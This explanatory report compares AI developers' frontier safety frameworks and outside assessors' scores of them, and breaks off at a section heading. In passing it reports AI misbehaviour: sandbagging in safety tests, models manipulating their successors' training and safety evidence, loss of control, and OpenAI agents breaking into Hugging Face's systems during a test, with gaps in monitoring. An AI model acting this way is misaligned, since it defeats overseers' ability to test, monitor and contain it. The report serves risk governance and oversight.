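# Safety frameworks at leading AI developers: why they are immature and why they differ

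## What a safety framework is and how it is meant to work

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking the computers that run a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. Companies mostly deal with offensive or mistaken answers in usage policies and product rules instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

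Staff use the framework to decide what to test and when to stop. Outsiders, who now include regulators in the European Union and California, use it to judge whether the company is doing what it promised. Both uses depend on the company writing down its plans before it needs them. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, argues that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some of the harms could be irreversible and a new ability can appear before anyone has built a safeguard for it.

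### From a named risk to a decision

The same study bases its description of a complete framework on those older industries. It describes a developer moving from a risk to a decision through a series of steps, each of which relies on the one before. Help with biological weapons can illustrate these steps.

The developer first names the risk and works out how it could happen. Suppose the risk is that someone with a science degree but no weapons training uses a model to make and release a known pathogen. In risk modelling, the developer traces the route from the model's answers to the deaths, through obtaining the pathogen, growing it and spreading it. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from this kind of analysis, by identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each route.

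Next the developer sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For the pathogen, to use invented figures, it might be one chance in 100,000 per year that the model enables an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Real frameworks tend to rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which Stelling and colleagues criticise for having no measurable condition attached. A developer that states no tolerance still accepts some amount of risk, set implicitly by the protections it chooses.

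Nobody can measure a probability like that directly, so the developer needs something it can observe. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that requires stronger protections once a model reaches it. Risk managers call the measure behind the threshold a key risk indicator. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the threshold that fits the example is reached when a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

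The developer then tests whether the model has reached a threshold. How useful the tests are depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A model can look harmless when it is not, because its safety training makes it refuse dangerous questions or because testers prompt it carelessly. If the tests miss that a model has reached a threshold, none of the later steps happens. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark on laboratory biology.

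Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply the matching protections. Containment measures are security controls that protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and keep a model from acting outside its permitted environment. Deployment safeguards guard against misuse through refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic's plan for its biological threshold includes both. It runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, and exempts some trusted users from them. Its own testers attack the safeguards, and it pays outsiders who find a way around them. It also maintains security controls.

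A mature framework also sets a safeguard threshold, because a list of protections doesn't show how effective they are. This threshold specifies how well protections must work once a model has reached a capability threshold. Risk managers call the measure it is based on a key control indicator. In the example, a developer might require that skilled testers fail to extract usable weapons instructions in a thousand hours of trying (another invented figure). This if-then pair of thresholds is only as sound as the risk modelling used to set it, which has to show why protections of that strength would bring the risk below the tolerance.

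Filters and locks offer less protection against a model that itself acts harmfully, so a framework also needs an assurance process, a way of producing evidence that the model will not do so. This evidence is needed well before any public release because of internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. Anthropic gives the example of models working inside AI companies, which would have the opportunity to manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. An assurance process can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would stop it from using the ability, or that it is unlikely to try. Safety cases are routine in some other industries, but OpenAI's *Towards safety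 cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as an aspiration that the company is still building towards.

The developer then compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protections are in place, with the tolerance from the second step. If novices could still get enough help to push the chance of an attack above one in 100,000, the developer strengthens the protections and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still too high, it does not release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes this assessment and recommends whether to deploy (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

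A framework can require safeguards before a model is deployed or earlier, during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may continue developing a model at the "High" level with suitable security, but will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax or skip a protection because of what rivals do or have released. The final decision then depends on rivals' actions as well as the residual risk.

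### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this type on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The UK government asked leading companies in 2023 to publish their safety policies, and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to support the request. OpenAI released a beta version of its framework on 18 December 2023, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document". Google DeepMind had published its own by May 2024.

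That month, sixteen companies agreed to a common set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they planned to stay below them, and continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

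The promises were voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds. The text recommends input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". It also allows a company to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. Two signatories could therefore both comply with thresholds that cannot be compared, such as a level of skill and a probability.

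Governments intended to close this gap. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Two and a half years later, OpenAI's leaders were still asking for industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November they called for these limits to begin with a threshold for whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

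The commitments also went well beyond what most signatories were doing. A forum post of May 2024, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, went through them paragraph by paragraph and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set thresholds, and that only Anthropic had largely turned a threshold into concrete tests. The post also criticized the commitments for omitting internal deployment, a possible source of much of the risk.

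More frameworks followed, with similar outlines. In December 2025 METR identified nine common elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, eliciting models' full capabilities in testing, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Six of the twelve frameworks had all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All twelve had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and an update procedure, but nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development and seven committed to full elicitation. These counts cover only whether an element appears in a document, not its quality.

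### Who has published one

Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. In the March 2026 version of their study, Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that have not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older list, notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

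A later assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports this. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, graded nine leading companies. The institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and urged Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not broken a promise, because unlike Mistral and Zhipu, they never signed the Seoul commitments.

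The published documents change often, so any statement about them needs a version number. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, still listed version 3.4 as the newest in November. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, which committed the company to more on pausing than the current version does. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the document's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

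Some companies now also keep a second document for legal purposes. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Anthropic has had a separate compliance framework since December 2025.

### Two kinds of shortcoming

Critics call the frameworks immature and inconsistent. The words refer to different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

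A framework is immature when parts of the chain are missing, vague or unverified. Three frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, lack capability thresholds. Vagueness is more common. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, so outsiders cannot predict what a company would do or show afterwards that it broke its word. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the customary report on them. Outsiders could see that lapse, but most such lapses would go unseen without an independent audit to verify compliance. These frameworks are being compared with an industry that has decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in so young a field.

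Frameworks are inconsistent when companies would treat the same model differently. For example, a model might give a biologist with a doctorate real help in designing a new pathogen, but be unable to replace the world-leading specialists the project would otherwise have to recruit. Under the Microsoft framework that METR quotes, this model would be at "High" risk because it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel biological threat. Under Anthropic's current policy, it would fall short of the threshold for novel weapons, which requires that a model can stand in for those specialists, though it might well have reached the lower threshold for helping novices. OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether the help "enables" the expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, and if they decided it did, the model would be at "Critical", the top of the company's scale. Cohere's framework does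 not cover biological weapons at all.

Some variation is reasonable. Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight than the others on risks specific to particular uses, and even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that there is no broad consensus on which risks belong in a framework beyond weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Mature frameworks could still differ, since two companies could complete every step carefully and accept different amounts of risk. But both companies would have written down how much risk they accept, so readers could see the disagreement. Because these tolerances are currently unstated or vague, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft and Anthropic set different thresholds because they accept different risks, because they interpret the evidence differently, or because they drafted the wording separately.

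## How outside assessors score the frameworks, and what they found

Two organisations have gone beyond METR's counts and graded what the frameworks contain. SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues, last revised in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, and part of each grade covers the company's framework. Both gave low marks, even to the top scorers, but they ranked some companies in a different order. Several places in SaferAI's ranking are separated by a point or less.

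### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues wrote 65 criteria covering the steps from identifying a risk to making a decision about it. Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain. One criterion, for example, is that the company defines a risk tolerance for every risk. A framework could express the tolerance as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Describing a scenario is enough to meet this criterion, but other criteria give credit for probabilities.

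The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers tolerances, capability thresholds and safeguard thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, the evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
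- Risk governance covers who decides, who checks, and what the company tells outsiders.

Every criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the matter, 10% means a bare acknowledgement, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") earn more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Within a dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered more. Where a company can reach a goal in two ways, such as testing a model itself or having outsiders test it, some criteria count only the better of the two.

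One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria took 780 judgements, and for each one the team published its reasoning, any relevant quotations and a suggested improvement.

The team read only the frameworks, because some companies publish far more than others and it worried that counting everything would favour the largest. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also counted research papers and model cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of scores on 65 criteria, which SaferAI released in July 2025.

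The main results of the March 2026 version are as follows.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
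| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic comes first with about a third of the available marks. Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less, and none reaches 50% in any dimension.

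Companies with the same total can have quite different faults. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16%. xAI does better than most at identifying risks, at 22%, but scores only 5% for treating them. It most needs to describe its protections. NVIDIA scores highest on governance, at 23%, but ten points lower than xAI on risk analysis. It most needs to set out how much risk it accepts and what would trigger a response.

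The companies' ranking is less reliable than the general level of their scores. Each overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, so a single dimension can change the order. Meta's four scores total 85 and Google DeepMind's total 81, so their overall scores round to 21% and 20%. Without governance, the two companies would tie at 23.3%, and without risk analysis, Google DeepMind would lead by 20% to 19.3%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that Meta has the better framework overall.

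Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would rank first with 32.7%, ahead of Anthropic with 29.3%, and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third to fifth. Some figures in the study's text and appendix differ from the table by a few points, which is another reason not to rely on small gaps between scores.

### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows the peer ceiling, the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision any company has adopted on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculated it from the highest mark on each criterion, using the usual weights, to distinguish provisions that some companies have left out from those that no company has yet written. A company can't easily argue that a provision is impossible to publish if another company has already published it.

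The table's 28% ceiling for risk analysis appears to be a mistake. It is OpenAI's own score, which would be the ceiling only if OpenAI had the best mark on every criterion in the dimension, and it does not. The study's appendix gives ceilings for the dimension's two components: 23% for setting a risk tolerance (weighted 35%) and 48% for turning that tolerance into thresholds (weighted 65%).

0.35 × 23% + 0.65 × 48% ≈ 39%

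That correction raises the overall ceiling from 51% to 54%, the figure in the study's abstract. A company that copied all of its peers' best provisions would therefore score about three times the median of 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling in the main table | Corrected peer ceiling | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 54% | 33 points |
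| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% | 22 points |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Governance has the highest ceiling and the widest gap. AI companies can borrow board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors from banking, aviation and nuclear power, where they have a long history. The researchers think the problem may be that most companies haven't adopted the good provisions that already exist. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and the researchers think the problem there may be missing methods, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk from a frontier model or to show how far a safeguard reduces it.

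The correction weakens this contrast but doesn't remove it. At 39%, the ceiling for risk analysis is still the lowest of the four. But it is more than twice the median, so companies could improve a good deal in that dimension too by copying each other. A ceiling can also be low for reasons other than missing methods. A company doesn't need new science to state what probability of catastrophe it would accept, although it may need new science to show that a model stays below that level. If no company has published such a number, some may not want to be held to one.

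The 75% ceiling for governance should also be read with caution, because it rests partly on provisions in a framework that the assessor, SaferAI, helped write. The study discloses that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, and G42 has the top mark on several governance criteria, including one for a management risk committee, where no other company scored above 25%. A different researcher also made the first pass over governance, so more generous marking could explain some of the difference between the dimensions, although the two reviewers should have limited this.

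A provision that one company can publish may be difficult for another to carry out. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these smaller or less advanced developers. They also suggest that companies with weaker models can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

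### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute judges companies' safety practices as a whole. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmarks and a 35-question survey. Five of the companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

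Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how closely the experts agreed on a company.

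| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The text of the index gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its table gives a C. The table is right, because a C+ corresponds to 2.3 on the Future of Life Institute's scale and OpenAI scored 2.28. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute publishes two editions a year, but in early December 2026 its homepage still listed the summer edition and no later one.

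Most companies that have published a framework got a higher grade for it than they did overall. Existential safety, where no company scored above a D+, lowers the overall grades most. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited Google DeepMind for tying its security requirements to levels developed by RAND, a research organisation. They thought Meta's threat modelling was strong but its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework names nobody with the authority to act on them. The main faults they found across the published frameworks were that few thresholds have numbers and independent oversight is weak.

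The lower grades in this domain reflect more than the quality of a published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing relevant commitments. Each received a D-, one step below xAI, which has published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, failed.

The overall grade also includes some indicators that have little to do with how a company manages risk. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both are in the information-sharing domain, so they don't affect the framework grades.

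Both assessments put Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Future of Life Institute took the structure of its framework domain from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare its own. The seven experts reached their own judgments, but they used SaferAI's headings and overlapping material. If SaferAI's criteria had omitted an important question, the index could easily have omitted it too.

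### Why the raters disagree

The assessors disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind above Meta, both overall and on frameworks.

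Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope. They scored only what the frameworks commit each company to, while the other two also counted safety research, model cards and other conduct. Meta's framework is more explicit about risk modelling and about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, such as a statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company with a large research programme and a cautiously worded framework would score lower under SaferAI's method than under the others.

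Scope probably explains most of the gap at AI Lab Watch, but it can't explain everything. Google DeepMind also beat Meta, by a C to a C-, in the institute's framework domain, which concentrates on the documents and uses SaferAI's own categories. Timing may be part of the reason, since the institute's experts saw evidence from 2026 that included newer versions of the frameworks. The experts also decided for themselves how much each criterion counted, and a focus on securing model weights would favour Google DeepMind, while a focus on threat modelling would favour Meta.

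Scores also depend on how detailed the criteria are. In 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a different rubric, which grades frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, including robustness. They did not use it to grade any company. Stelling and colleagues object that criteria as broad as robustness do not specify which practices would satisfy them. For example, one careful grader might read Google DeepMind's wording on safety cases as allowing the framework to adapt to new evidence, while another might read it as a promise that the company can ignore.

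SaferAI's checklists settle more of these questions in advance, which makes the scores easier to reproduce. But the choice of checklist reflects a judgement about what good risk management looks like, and that judgement applies to every company. The researchers expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but nobody has tested this by grading the same set of frameworks both ways.

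Raters can also agree on what a document contains and disagree about whether it is an improvement. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if its rivals don't. One of the institute's reviewers said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the same revision, is milder. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow, and that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. A scorer who rewards strong promises will lower the mark after such a change, but one who considers whether the company would keep them may not.

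### How far the scores can be trusted

SaferAI scores companies' documents, so its scores will be too low for a company that does more than it writes down, and too high for one that does less. For example, xAI's score would be the same whether or not the company had published the test results it promised for Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues defend this approach by saying that their criteria cover practices a company ought to make public anyway, so a thin document is already a fault. The institute looked more closely at conduct in its other domains, where it considered test reports, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. But it could not check the companies' official reports, so it had to assume they were truthful.

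Even as a measure of documents, the scores are weak evidence of whether a provision would work. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to find a problem. A company could reach the peer ceiling of 54% by copying the best provisions into one document, without having built any of the safeguards.

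The marks also depend on judgement, and some criteria carry enough weight that a single judgement can change the ranking. Coverage of known risks, for example, accounts for 5% of the overall score, because it is half of a component that makes up 40% of a dimension worth a quarter of the total. Moving a company from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" on this criterion raises its mark from 25% to 50% and its overall score by 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind. The large gaps are more reliable, because reasonable graders might swap neighbouring companies but would be very unlikely to raise Cohere's score from 8% to Anthropic's 34%.

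The low scores are measured against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. It describes what people would expect based on established risk management in older industries, and nobody has shown that an AI company could meet all of it today. A score of 18% does not mean that a company has dealt with 18% of the risk. The benchmark also comes largely from SaferAI itself, since three of the study's six authors helped write the earlier paper that set out the criteria. Stelling and colleagues point out that many of the criteria include practices with broad support in a survey of experts, and that some resemble the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

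A company with a different purpose will do badly against such a standard. Some of the low marks for NVIDIA and Cohere reflect their emphasis on risks in particular uses, which METR notes. The marks are still informative about how the two companies would handle a catastrophic risk, but less so about how carefully they manage the risks of their ordinary products.

SaferAI's role in writing G42's framework raises a similar difficulty. A company advised by the people who wrote a standard will tend to produce a document that meets it, so G42's third place need not be a sign of favouritism. But its score of 24% is a weaker guide to how G42 compares with companies that wrote their frameworks without such help.

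Finally, the scores go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, a month before the latest version of the study appeared. The change could affect the ranking. A policy on halting development when safeguards fall short accounts for 3.25% of the overall score, and Anthropic had received half marks for it. If a new assessment gave Anthropic nothing on that criterion and changed no other mark, its total would fall from about 34.3% to 32.6%, just below OpenAI's 33.3%. The real result might differ, because the revised policy still addresses pausing and a full rescoring could also raise other marks.

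The institute's experts saw the February revision but not the version that took effect in July. SaferAI has updated its public ratings since March, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so its scores may soon be out of date too.

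## Finding the risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable

A framework can only limit risks that the developer has thought of. Risk management therefore begins by deciding which known risks apply to the developer's models and looking for others that nobody has listed yet.

### Which known risks the companies cover

Most companies choose from the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess all four (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025).

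The frameworks cover more risks than they did when SaferAI scored them, though some omissions remain. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework, added loss of control to the company's earlier list. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026) includes cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has separate thresholds for loss of control and advanced autonomy.

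| Company and version | Main risks covered | Outside the main list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons; several autonomy risks |
| Google DeepMind, version scored by SaferAI | All four | None of the four |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Nuclear and radiological weapons; manipulation |
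| Anthropic, March 2025 policy, since replaced | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research | Persuasion |
| Cohere, version scored by SaferAI | Risks tied to particular uses | Radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomy and self-replication |

Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they leave out. OpenAI at least publishes a test for what it puts in. Its framework tracks a capability closely, with tests and safeguards at each covered release, if the risk meets five criteria:

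- **Plausible:** OpenAI can trace a route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the abilities that matter for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly stop it from following.

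In April 2025, OpenAI used these criteria to reorganise its list and removed persuasion from the framework. It says that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of its challenges need society-wide solutions, but it does not explain which criterion persuasion fails. A campaign that slowly wears down trust in elections might do great damage and still miss the last criterion if people could reverse the damage. OpenAI still restricts political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations.

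The practical argument for the change is that a test before release may reveal little about an influence operation, which depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, so monitoring after release may do more good. But product rules set no capability threshold that would hold a model back. Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, as one of four systemic risks. The framework describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and defines no levels for it, although it defines three for each of the other risks.

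Cohere rejects autonomy and self-replication risks for a different reason, arguing that studies of them are immature and often lack clear theories of how harm would occur. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of these risks, but it doesn't show that they are small. A company can also take precautions against a poorly understood risk before it has a mature test for it. OpenAI faced similar gaps in the evidence and created "research categories" for risks that it cannot yet measure well or that could weaken its other safeguards. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests. If OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging in testing, it suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

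### Searching for risks nobody has listed

No company scored above 10% on identifying new kinds of risk. To score higher, a company would have to commit in its framework to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers to check. Amazon and G42 suggest that their red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". But Stelling and colleagues found no framework designed to discover new categories of risk, and none that scored above 10% for using red-teamers' findings to update its risk models.

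Meta's current framework, which is newer than those scores, describes a fuller process. Meta holds workshops with its own and outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, or new routes to known ones, and then designs tests for what they find. It says it also runs such exercises to judge whether models with new capabilities pose new risks. But experts can only propose dangers they can imagine, so the workshops complement open-ended testing of the model itself.

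Older industries also learn from incidents. Oil companies call a risk "known" if they have documented it and either accepted it or planned for it, and "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if somebody in it did. They investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones. This comparison comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The essay does not speak for the whole institute.

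OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxing, the isolation of a program from other systems, could undermine control of every other risk. It knew about this kind of danger but misjudged where it would arise. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had concentrated on the activities the company considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. OpenAI then extended its monitoring, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A list of risks would not have prevented the break-in without a good understanding of how each risk could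 arise.

### Modelling how a risk becomes harm

In its risk modelling, Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, describes a scenario that would produce it, and identifies the abilities a model would need. One outcome in the version of Meta's framework that SaferAI scored is an automated attack on a large company's well-defended computer network. In the scenario, a model carries out the whole attack without help, more cheaply or much faster than hired criminals could. The model would need to solve complex security challenges as reliably as a professional, an ability Meta can test.

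This structure also exposes assumptions to criticism. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so a model that gave substantial help could fall below them if other tools could give the same help. Version 2 bases them on whether a model would "substantially contribute".

xAI goes further for biological and chemical weapons. The framework that SaferAI scored broke the path to a weapon into five concrete steps, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best practice in the industry because no other framework publishes a risk model. Listing the steps helps a developer find the ones an attacker can't do without and put safeguards there. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a later version from December, describes that strategy, with several layers of safeguards at critical steps. Even so, Meta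 scored only 41% for risk modelling and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

No company publishes the probability or severity of the scenarios it models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Neither company connects these ratings to a model of how the harm would happen.

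A simple calculation shows what such a connection would add. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups try to carry out an attack each year and that an attempt has to pass three stages, each with a 10% chance of success:

10 attempts × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 successful attacks a year

That is one success per century on average. If an AI model doubled the chance of success at every stage, the average would rise to 0.08 successes a year, or eight per century. Modest help at each stage multiplies into a large increase in risk. A developer could miss this increase if it tested the stages separately and judged each result unremarkable.

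### Why severity alone sets no limit

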